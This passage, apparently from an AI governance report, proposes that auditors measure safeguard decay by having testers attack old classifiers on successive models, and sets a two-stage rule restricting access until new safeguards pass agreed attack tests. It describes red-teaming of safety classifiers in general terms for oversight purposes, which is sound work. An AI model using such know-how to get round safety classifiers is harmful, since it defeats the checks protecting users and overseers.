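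An auditor could get some evidence of how well safeguards built for one model would work on the next. Suppose the developer has replaced the classifiers it built for its previous model. The auditor could run the old classifiers, unchanged, on both the previous and current models and have the same testers attack each. If one attack in 100 succeeded on the previous model and three in 100 on the current one, the auditor should expect the safeguards to be weaker still on the next model. A developer whose safeguards weakened that quickly would need to show that it could repair them quickly too. The comparison would not reveal entirely new dangers, but it would be better evidence than a test on one model alone.

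The most sensible rule is to split the safeguard requirement between two stages, before training and before wider access. Before training, the developer should show that its current safeguards cover every way of reaching its models, that it has enough staff to adapt those safeguards, and that it can block whole subjects if its classifiers are not precise enough. It should also agree with the regulator on the attacks that the new safeguards must withstand. Until the safeguards pass those tests on the new model, only the people training and testing it should have access. In the worked example, the developer could meet the pre-training conditions during the six months it spends finishing SL4, so the safeguard requirement need not delay the run.
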